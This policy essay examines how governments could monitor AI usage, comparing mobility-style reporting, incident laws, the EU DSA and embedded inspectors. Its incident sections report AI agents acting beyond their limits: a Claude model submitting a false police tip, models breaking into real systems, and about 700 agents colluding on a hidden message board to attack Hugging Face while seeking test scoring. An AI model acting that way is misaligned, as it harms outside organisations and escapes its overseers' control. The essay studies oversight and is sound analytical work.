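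These figures cover only Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which people mostly manage for themselves. They exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and business accounts, for which OpenAI publishes separate adoption figures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that such omissions understate use at work and in education. For a safety regulator, the lack of Codex data is a bigger problem, because an agent that writes and runs code can do more damage than a chatbot that drafts an email.

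An earlier OpenAI study used about 1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Sherwood News noted that the messages came only from logged-in adults who had not opted out of sharing them for training. The exclusion respects users' wishes, but people with something to hide have more reason than most to opt out or not to log in.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use its data to study their own questions: a lab at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. They used the tool formerly called Clio, so they saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

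The Stanford lab found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. Legal and financial guidance was a common example, so a consumer-protection agency could use this finding.

Claude answers the researcher's question for every conversation, and Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories. Nobody can read the conversations to catch the mistake. Anthropic's own staff address this by refining a question over several weeks, but Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review each time an outside researcher revised one. The outside researchers instead practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat's users are more casual than Claude's, and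 some questions that worked well there failed on Claude conversations.

Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users had got past its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed. That seems sensible for a public release, though a safety regulator would want to see those categories. No regulator took part in the pilot. Anthropic found it slow and expensive to run, and is still deciding how far to expand it.

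### Reports on misuse

The companies' misuse reports give much more detail on individual cases but few totals. OpenAI publishes a series called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, and Anthropic publishes threat intelligence reports. Both describe accounts the companies have already closed.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes hackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, using Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and told the authorities and the organisations it knew were affected before publishing its account in mid-November. Everyone else learned about it two months later than Anthropic did.

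OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. Such a number is hard to interpret because a rise could mean that abuse is growing or that OpenAI has become better at finding it, and the count leaves out whatever the company missed. AI companies also choose which cases to describe in their reports, so an official can't use the reports to compare providers.

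### What the laws require

| Law | What a company must provide | When | Routine usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 15 days, summaries about every three months | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports | From January 2027, incidents within 72 hours | None |
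| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit | From January 2027, with yearly audits from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Documents about the model, and incident reports | Incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code | None, though officials can request information |
| EU Digital Services Act | User numbers, risk assessments, and data on request | User numbers every six months, assessments yearly | A count of users |

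SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties, including the safety framework, fall on those that also have over $500 million in yearly revenue. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law gives that phrase a narrow meaning:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury
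- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An AI-assisted fraud that cost its victims $500 million wouldn't count. The 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company that takes six months to notice one hasn't missed the deadline. If people are in imminent danger, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

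The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary without naming companies. Only the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty against a large developer that fails to report, of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the heavier duties cover, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

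New York's RAISE Act cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline helps only after the developer knows what has happened. Illinois instead requires large developers to hire independent auditors. An auditor might look at how a company monitors its users, but the state would receive the auditor's judgement, not a feed of usage data.

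The United States has no federal counterpart to these laws. An older federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and OpenAI files such reports. The largest services can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report. Unlike the state AI laws, this requirement can give overseers information about what a particular user did, but it covers only one type of crime, and companies don't have to look for it.

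### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model must keep technical documents about how it built and tested the model and give them to the AI Office on request. Companies that offer the most powerful models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

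The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to fundamental rights. The time again runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

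None of this produces a regular flow of usage data. Under the Act, the Commission may consider how many businesses and individuals use a model when deciding whether it is powerful enough for the extra duties, so officials may ask for those numbers. The Commission can also demand any further information it needs to check compliance, which could include usage records in a particular investigation. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are far larger than the American penalties, but they enforce a duty to answer requests, so officials must first think of what to ask for.

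### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's strongest claim to see how people use a chatbot comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which was written before chatbots were popular. Under the DSA, a search engine or online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU takes on extra duties once the Commission designates it. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category that had previously contained only Google Search and Bing.

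Lawyers debated for years whether ChatGPT was a search engine, because it composes an answer, whereas Google traditionally returned a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it should count as one, and that the number of users left no doubt. OpenAI had reported an average of 120.4 million EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025. Its next figure, for the six months to March 2026, was 159.1 million, almost a third higher.

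Those numbers come from OpenAI itself, and PPC Land (2026) notes that the Commission publishes such counts without endorsing the method behind them. The count is still a rare usage figure that the law requires an AI company to publish regularly, though it is only about as informative as a count of the people who took a taxi in the past six months.

Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators and researchers a way to learn more. The Commission, or the Irish regulator that supervises OpenAI's European company, can demand the data it needs to check whether OpenAI is complying with the Act, and can make OpenAI explain how its algorithms work. These powers suit particular inquiries better than routine monitoring, because the regulator has to decide what it needs and why.

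Researchers apply for vetted status through the national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and show that they need it to study "systemic risks" such as harm to elections, public health or children. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

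OpenAI could object that a request threatens its security or its trade secrets. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) lists trade secrets and confidentiality among the limits on researchers' access. But a company that objects under Article 40 must propose another way to provide the data. This improves on California's ride-hailing rules, which let Lyft keep its reports out of public view for years while the commission considered its claims.

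Early experience in Germany is less encouraging. PPC Land reports that the German regulator received eight requests for researcher access by the end of 2025, and that applicants withdrew six of them. Article 40 also lets researchers without vetted status collect publicly accessible data from a service. This helps them study social networks, where people post in public, but hardly any ChatGPT conversations are public.

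### Do ordinary chats count?

The 159.1 million users are those who used ChatGPT to search the web. A person who asks it to draft a letter or talk through a divorce may never trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the Commission doesn't appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision. They compare the case to that of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. If the Commission follows that precedent, researchers might get data on which news sites ChatGPT cites, but not on conversations where it gives medical advice without searching the web.

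One argument for a wider reading is that the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. Another is that the same kind of model produces ChatGPT's search answers and its other replies, so studying one can reveal something about the other even if the chat function isn't a related system. The chatbot risks that worry people most, such as effects on users' mental health, arise largely in chats that need no search. If the designation excludes those chats, it would leave out much of what makes ChatGPT different from Google.

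Nobody has tested this yet, because the new duties don't apply until about the end of the year. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the most reliable source for the exact date, gives the companies four months, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) also says four months but puts the deadline at the end of November, only three months after the designation.

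Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission does impose fines, but slowly. It designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026. If a case against OpenAI took as long, it would end in late 2028.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was using one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case.

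The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police had the tip in their records from the first day but did not know that an AI had written it. Anthropic had a record of what its model had done, but the police found out only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after the event. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October.

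The public found out two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped the case with others in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw or worked around a restriction on a real website. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. People know about Philadelphia because its police department spoke publicly. Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

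It seems to have done all this voluntarily. Nobody was hurt, so the case fell far short of a critical safety incident in California, and New York's 72-hour rule had not taken effect. Even a one-hour legal deadline would have made no difference here.

An 81-day delay is also long by the standards of the transport mandates. New York's slowest current reports, from small dispatch companies, arrive within about 63 days of a trip. The city can expect them whether or not anyone at the company has noticed a problem.

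### An incident that took seven months to find

Anthropic had a longer delay in a more serious case. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering records to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

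*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then ran software over roughly 481 million transcripts to look for signs of internet access. The software flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Preparing files for METR made Anthropic look at records it had overlooked, so METR's involvement helped before METR had read anything. Companies uploaded the same columns to the New York taxi commission every month, so they had little reason to re-examine their own files. An outsider who asks for something unusual may get more information from a company than one who receives a standard report.

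A copy of the raw logs would also be of limited use to a small agency. Reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. A regulator would need an AI model to read them, and would then have to judge how much that model had missed. Anthropic's first search shows that the most important omission may be a set of files that nobody thought to include.

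### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

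Hugging Face could see intruders on its own systems, but neither it nor a government could have seen the message board or the agents' reasons from there. Both were in OpenAI's records, and a useful public account of them appeared only after METR examined the case.

The account came out within weeks, which is quick for an investigation, but METR was reconstructing an attack that had already happened. It had no live view of the agents. Knowing about the message board earlier would have been useful, because the agents had to communicate with each other before hundreds of them could join the attack.

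It is debatable whether the law required OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody died, so California's law would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The European code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems more likely to apply. Under either rule, a report filed on time would have contained only OpenAI's own early description, written before anyone independent had counted the agents.

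### Where nobody outside is looking

All of these cases became known because the company had kept the records and still controlled the model. In large parts of AI use, at least one of those conditions is not met.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually have no record of how the models are used. A firm that rents out computers may hold some logs if it runs the model for customers, but someone using a private machine need not keep any. The incident laws don't help much, because a developer can't report an incident within 72 hours if it never hears about it. A downloaded model also has no monthly user count that could bring it under the DSA.

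The published figures also miss some AI use sold through cloud platforms. Anthropic's June index covers only the API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so it leaves out businesses that reach Claude through Amazon or Google. If banks or hospitals prefer to buy through their existing cloud provider, the figures will understate their use of AI, and readers can't tell by how much.

Customers with zero data retention leave no prompts or responses to examine later, and even 30 days of logs is short compared with the delays above. If a customer's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip and no safety filter had flagged the activity, a 30-day log would have expired 51 days before the police heard about it. A 30-day log of the January break-in would have expired by the end of February or early March.

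The companies' own use of their models is perhaps the most important gap, because both the Philadelphia tip and the Hugging Face attack began there. This use is also growing fast. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead of reading it all, employees now build tools to keep track of the agents.

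The public usage statistics are about customers, so they don't cover this work. California's SB 53 covers it more directly than most laws, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries might mention that thousands of agents are running, but they would not show officials what any of those agents did.

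## Which mobility mechanisms would work for AI?

A regulator would probably learn more about AI use from weekly totals and a right to query a company's records than from a live copy of every conversation. The live copy would leave nothing out, but the regulator would have to find a few dangerous conversations among a vast number of ordinary ones, and it would hold everyone's private messages while it searched.

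### Summary tables in a common format

Scooter companies can already send cities monthly totals in a standard MDS format, and Seattle collected ride-hailing totals by ZIP code. In an AI version, each provider would count conversations by purpose, product and region, and send the counts on a fixed day.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists data a government could request, including the number of users and requests, use by industry and region, and the purpose of requests (such as screening job applicants). It also lists the extent to which applications give models tools such as a web browser, as well as refused requests and closed accounts. Most items have a drawback. Figures by industry might show rivals where a market is open, and counts of closed accounts could encourage companies to look less hard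 for misuse, because those that find more would look worse.

Such a table would show gradual changes, such as hospitals coming to depend on one provider or a rise in the number of agents that can run code, but not an individual attack. It would reach the regulator within days or weeks and reduce users' privacy only slightly, as long as the groups were large. The easiest way for a provider to game it would be to redefine categories. For example, counting "security testing" as "software development" would lower a worrying count without any change in what customers do.

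Governments could begin collecting AI usage data without a new law. Payment companies give aggregate data to Britain's Office for National Statistics, and Stein and colleagues suggest this arrangement as a model. They warn that voluntary schemes depend on goodwill, so the most cooperative firms may supply most of the data. The same office can compel businesses to answer surveys under a 2017 Act, and that power would suit a mandatory version.

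The format for AI usage data should be simple at first. *Mobility Data Sharing* (D'Agostino, Pellaton and Brown, 2019) describes how TriMet, the transit agency in Portland, Oregon, published its timetable in 2005 as CSV files that Google Maps could read. Any agency could make such files, and more than a thousand transit operators now use the format. A later version for live arrivals requires more technical skill, and smaller agencies have struggled to adopt it.

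### A continuous feed of individual records

An AI provider could send the regulator every prompt and response in a live feed, like the one Los Angeles has for scooters. The feed would have the shortest delay of any mechanism and would contain evidence of almost any misuse on the provider's servers. It would also intrude the most on users' privacy, and after *Chatrie* an American court would probably treat it as a search.

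Even so, it would help little with rare misuse. Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with AI models in a day, 1,000 of them are dangerous, and the regulator runs a filter that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 999,999 | 1,000,899 |
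| Not flagged | 100 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,101 |

The filter raises about 1 million false alarms for 900 true ones, so only one alarm in about 1,100 is real. At one minute per alarm, the agency would need nearly 2,100 reviewers working eight hours every day. For even half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1.1 million ordinary conversations.

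Anthropic met a version of this problem in its search for break-ins, which produced 2.3 million flagged transcripts for each one it found.

Grouping conversations by account would help a great deal. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous conversations came from 50 accounts with 20 each, and every other account also had 20. If reviewers looked only at accounts with at least three flagged conversations, they would find practically all 50. They would also see only about 56 innocent accounts out of 50 million if the filter's mistakes were random. But a toxicologist or a security tester would set off the filter repeatedly, so the number of innocent accounts would be higher, though still far below a million.

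This improvement depends on knowing which conversations belong to the same person. The scooter feed had no rider ID, which was one reason the court accepted it. An AI feed would be much worse at finding misuse without account IDs, but including them would give the government a file on every user. The provider already groups conversations by account, so it makes more sense for the provider to run the filter.

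A company could also manipulate a feed by leaving out a whole set of files, and an agency receiving a billion records a day might not notice.

*OpenAI's Telemetry* (Asimov's Addendum, 2025) proposes a narrower approach, in which companies would give auditors part of their telemetry through a secure connection with limited visibility. Engineers divide telemetry into logs, traces and metrics. A log records an event, such as a safety filter stopping a reply. A trace follows one request through each step, such as turning a question into two web searches. A metric is a measurement, such as the average response time. An open standard called OpenTelemetry would make the companies' data comparable.

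Collecting agent telemetry is a better idea than copying conversations, because an agent's trace shows what it did and companies already collect such data. But companies choose what to measure for business reasons, so the telemetry may leave out what worries a regulator. Regulators should also avoid asking the model for the data. When one writer asked ChatGPT about their own use, it reported 24 active days, while their exported account data showed 29. Most of the other figures didn't match either.

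### Questions sent to the company's records

With querying at source, the regulator sends the company a question and receives only the result, while the company keeps the records. None of the transport mandates worked this way. New York's taxi commission used to ask a base for a single dispatch record after a complaint, and Chicago requests vehicle positions on demand, but both regulators received the records rather than just the result of a query. The nearest precedent is Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers.

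An agency can use a query to answer a question that nobody foresaw when designing the weekly table. After an attack that used a new technique, for example, it could ask every provider how many accounts had tried that technique in the past month. No provider could find the total across all companies alone. Getting the answer might take hours or days, provided the companies still had the records.

The privacy risk is moderate because comparing the answers to narrow questions can identify an individual, just as comparing published counts can. A minimum group size blocks the simplest attempts to identify people, and a reviewer can find the rest by checking a permanent record of every query.

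The main weakness is that the company does the searching, and it could read a question too narrowly or search the wrong files. A regulator that relies on queries therefore needs a way to check the answers. It also needs a law that compels companies to respond but lets them take objections to a neutral reviewer before they do, which would meet the requirement in *Patel*.

### Incident reports

California's yearly accident reports are a weak precedent, but other transport regulators have done better. The federal road-safety agency requires developers of automated driving systems to report crashes within a day, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues). In aviation, people can report near misses confidentially to a NASA-run system, with some protection from penalties.

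Gailmard and colleagues examined 11 such systems in health, transport and digital security. For AI, they recommend mandatory reports for only a short list of severe events, because a broad list would overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. Reports of everything else would be voluntary. A company that reported promptly would get a "safe harbour" from punishment unless it had been wilfully negligent.

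Writing that list is hard. A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

Incident reports expose little private information because each concerns one event. They reveal harm only after it has happened, and only if the company notices it, so a company can avoid reporting by not looking. The EU and some American states can already require these reports, although they define incidents narrowly.

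An incident count is also hard to interpret without figures on use. Ten break-ins a month would be alarming if agents had completed a million tasks, but less so if they had completed 100 million. Gailmard and colleagues call usage statistics essential for this reason, and it is a good argument for having the weekly table as well.

### Outside researchers and custodians

D'Agostino and colleagues wanted a trusted third party to hold mobility data and give cities and researchers controlled access. The University of Washington's transport repository is close to that. Vetted researchers are well suited to questions that don't need a quick answer, such as whether long conversations with a chatbot worsen depression. Their research would probably take months or years, so it can't help with an attack in progress.

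A company can influence the findings by drawing out each application or by choosing friendly researchers, as Lyft did when it hired two academics to study its trip data. Asking users to donate their chats avoids some of the legal problems, but Stein and colleagues warn that people who know they are sharing will be an unrepresentative sample.

A custodian that stored raw conversations from several providers could spot a user who splits a project across providers. It would also be a very attractive target for thieves and spies. The custodian would do better to leave the records with the providers and send them queries. The EU already has a legal route for vetted researchers, while the United States would need a new law or the providers' consent.

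### Inspectors inside the company

Los Angeles's testers worked on the street, and none of the cities placed staff inside Uber or Bird. The precedent for placing staff inside companies comes from banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited that precedent in September 2026 when he committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access".

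*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that Congress require embedded evaluators at frontier AI companies. The law would also cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI improving itself, and the pace of frontier development. These five principles do not include regular reporting on how customers use AI.

Anthropic began its own arrangement in October with six researchers from METR. They have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and argues that evaluators can examine evidence that would help criminals or competitors if the company published it.

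Inspectors are the best way to learn about a company's internal use of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what access can add. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public read this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. An inspector may see a problem the day it arises, without waiting for a report.

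The public may not get the evidence either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. For the embedded team, Anthropic has promised narrower grounds for redaction, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and it can't veto publication. Khan suggests a further safeguard for companies' safety reports that would also work here. The regulator would receive an unredacted copy, and someone independent would settle disputes over what to remove.

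Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies and work in a building that also hosts some of them, as METR itself disclosed. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection is the most serious, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor and Uber couldn't dismiss New York's taxi commission.

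Government inspectors would solve that problem. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a public agency could assess them directly rather than certify private firms to do it. But the agency would have to hire people who had worked at those developers, and it would need conflict-of-interest rules and a law granting it entry to the companies' premises and systems. The effect on privacy depends on what inspectors may open, since they can study an internal agent without reading customers' chats.

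### The six mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Mobility precedent | What it would reveal | Delay | Privacy cost | How a company could game it | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary tables | MDS monthly totals; Seattle's ZIP code counts | Trends in use | Days or weeks | Low | Change the categories | Voluntary agreement or a reporting law |
| Continuous feed | Los Angeles scooters | Nearly everything on the provider's servers, but rare misuse is hard to find | Seconds | Very high | Leave out files or move traffic | A broad law that courts might strike down |
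| Querying at source | None | Answers to specific new questions | Hours or days | Moderate | Search too narrowly | A duty to answer, with a right to object |
| Incident reports | California's yearly accident reports | Harm the company has noticed | Days after discovery | Low | Avoid looking | A duty to report listed events |
| Researchers or a custodian | University of Washington repository | Causes and long-term effects | Months or years | Moderate, or high if the custodian stores chats | Choose the researchers or delay access | A right of access, as in the EU |
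| Inspectors inside | None; banking has one | Internal use and the reasons for incidents | Same day for inspectors, months for the public | Depends on what they may open | Withhold or redact evidence | A right of entry that the company can't revoke |

### A design for one provider

These mechanisms work better together because each covers something the others miss. The design below is a hypothetical example for a single large provider, and its numbers are starting points.

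Every Friday, the provider sends a CSV file covering the week that ended the previous Sunday. The data is therefore five to 11 days old when it arrives. One row might look like this:

| Field | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Week and model | 7–13 December 2026, Model A | Dates any change |
| Route | API | Separates the app, the API, cloud platforms and the company's own staff |
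| Region | Western Europe | Shows where use is growing |
| Main purpose | Software development | Shows what people use the model for |
| Tools | Runs code and browses the web | Shows how much the model can do unaided |
| Conversations or agent tasks | 41,200,000 | Gives a base for judging incidents |
| Accounts | 310,000 | Separates many users from a few heavy ones |
| Requests blocked | 18,400 | Shows how often the safeguards act |
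| Accounts closed for misuse | 120 | The same |
| Version of filters and categories | 14, changed this week | Explains sudden jumps |
| Share with no stored text | 22% | Shows how much nobody can check later |

With four routes, ten regions, 20 purposes and four levels of tool use, the file has at most 3,200 rows for each model, few enough to open in an ordinary spreadsheet program. Cloud companies would have to supply the counts for their own platforms.

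Each row must cover at least 1,000 accounts. The provider merges smaller groups into a broader region or purpose, much as Chicago gives only the district for some trips. It also rounds every count to the nearest ten. These rules deliberately hide rare events, so the regulator has to learn about those another way.

The provider must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the harm is continuing. The law would list observable events, such as a model entering another organisation's system without permission or sending false information to a public body. The provider must also search its agents' records for these events every week and say how many records it searched, so that it can't escape the deadline by not looking. A weekly search would probably have found the false tip in Philadelphia within days, not after 81 days.

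The regulator may send queries, and the provider has five working days to answer, or one day in an emergency. Before answering, the provider can raise an objection with an independent reviewer. No answer may cover fewer than 1,000 accounts unless the reviewer agrees in advance. To be able to answer, the provider keeps basic records for 90 days, including the time, account, tools and filter results. It deletes the text on its usual schedule unless the regulator asks it to preserve records of a particular incident. Ninety days would still have been too short to cover the January break-in that Anthropic found in August.

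Finally, auditors visit every three months and compare a random sample of conversations with the table. They read the conversations on the provider's premises and take away only the results. With 1,000 conversations, they could estimate a 5% error rate in the categories to within about 1.4 percentage points.

Random samples can't show how much dangerous use the filter misses. In the earlier example, the filter missed 100 dangerous conversations, and an auditor would have to read about 10 million unflagged conversations to expect to find one of them. Auditors should instead send test requests from ordinary accounts, as Los Angeles's testers rented ordinary scooters. If the filter caught 180 of 200 test requests, its true detection rate for requests of that kind would plausibly be between 85% and 93%.

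### Objections to the design

The most obvious objection is that this is surveillance. The table contains no names or messages, and it would tell officials less about any one person than the record of a single scooter trip. The queries and the 90-day records are harder to defend. A future government could ask how many people in a region had sought advice on abortion or protest, and even a total might frighten those people. The law could limit queries to listed safety purposes, require the regulator to publish each one after a delay, and bar it from passing answers to the police. But police could still seek a warrant for the provider's own records, which the mandate would make the provider keep for longer. Only a shorter retention period would really address that, and it would also make incidents discovered late harder to investigate.

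Cost is a smaller problem for the provider, which already collects most of this data. Sorting conversations by purpose would be extra work, but the provider could sort only a random sample. With a million conversations, it could estimate the share of a purpose that accounts for 1% of use to within 0.02 percentage points. D'Agostino and colleagues warn that heavy reporting rules can raise prices and deter companies from entering a market, so the mandate should cover only the largest providers.

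The regulator may have more trouble meeting the cost. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million for 2024. Khan says a 2026 House draft implies about $100 million a year for its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that expert staff would be the main difficulty. An agency that can't afford auditors should ask for fewer data fields and check them properly.

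Thieves would gain little from the table, but some fields could help attackers. If blocked requests fell sharply after a filter changed, an attacker might guess that the new filter was weaker. The public should therefore get a less detailed table some months later, without the filter information. Incident reports are more sensitive because they may describe a flaw that still exists, so the regulator should store them separately.

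Manipulation is the best-supported objection. Uber and Lyft used lockouts to raise a number without falsifying it, and an AI provider could similarly move its riskiest customers to a service that stores no text, or might stop closing accounts if the closures looked bad. The regulator can reduce the incentive by punishing only missing or false entries and attaching no fine or benefit to any value in the table. A rise in the share with no stored text would at least show that some activity had moved.

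A provider might recognise the people running planted tests, as Uber did with Greyball, so testers should use ordinary payment cards and varied accounts. Testers still can't check the company's internal use, so the design would need inspectors for that.

### What could replace the permit?

With no permit to withdraw, a government would need control over something else that an AI company can't easily do without.

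A register of models comes closest to a city permit. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register frontier models before releasing them and update the entries twice a year. Businesses could use only registered models, and a developer that broke the rules would pay a percentage of its yearly turnover. The proposal deliberately avoids licences, but the register would work much like a permit if a government could also remove a company from it for failing to send its usage table. The company would then lose its business customers, although individuals could perhaps still use its app.

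The government could apply milder pressure through its purchases. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law includes what Khan calls a "procurement gate", a condition on selling AI to the government. Companies that accept the condition would also consent to the reporting. The condition would have little effect on a company that doesn't want government contracts.

A power to block releases would be stronger. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't block them. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. The same month, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

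Either power could also enforce usage reporting, but the threat to delay a new model would be more credible than the threat to withdraw an existing one. Officials would hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks rely on, because doing so would harm many people who had done nothing wrong. Delaying a company's next model until its reports were complete would not affect existing users, but would still cost the company a great deal in a fast-moving market. The delay should apply to the whole company. Otherwise, the company could release the model through a subsidiary, much as Uber relied on its sixth base in New York.

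All of this requires legislation, which looks uncertain. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and let companies police themselves. Amodei's call for legislation had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

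Some objections concern who is making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. That is a good reason for Congress to write its own rules, but a weaker reason to reject inspectors. Until Congress does write rules, METR's main recourse if Anthropic withholds evidence is to say so publicly.
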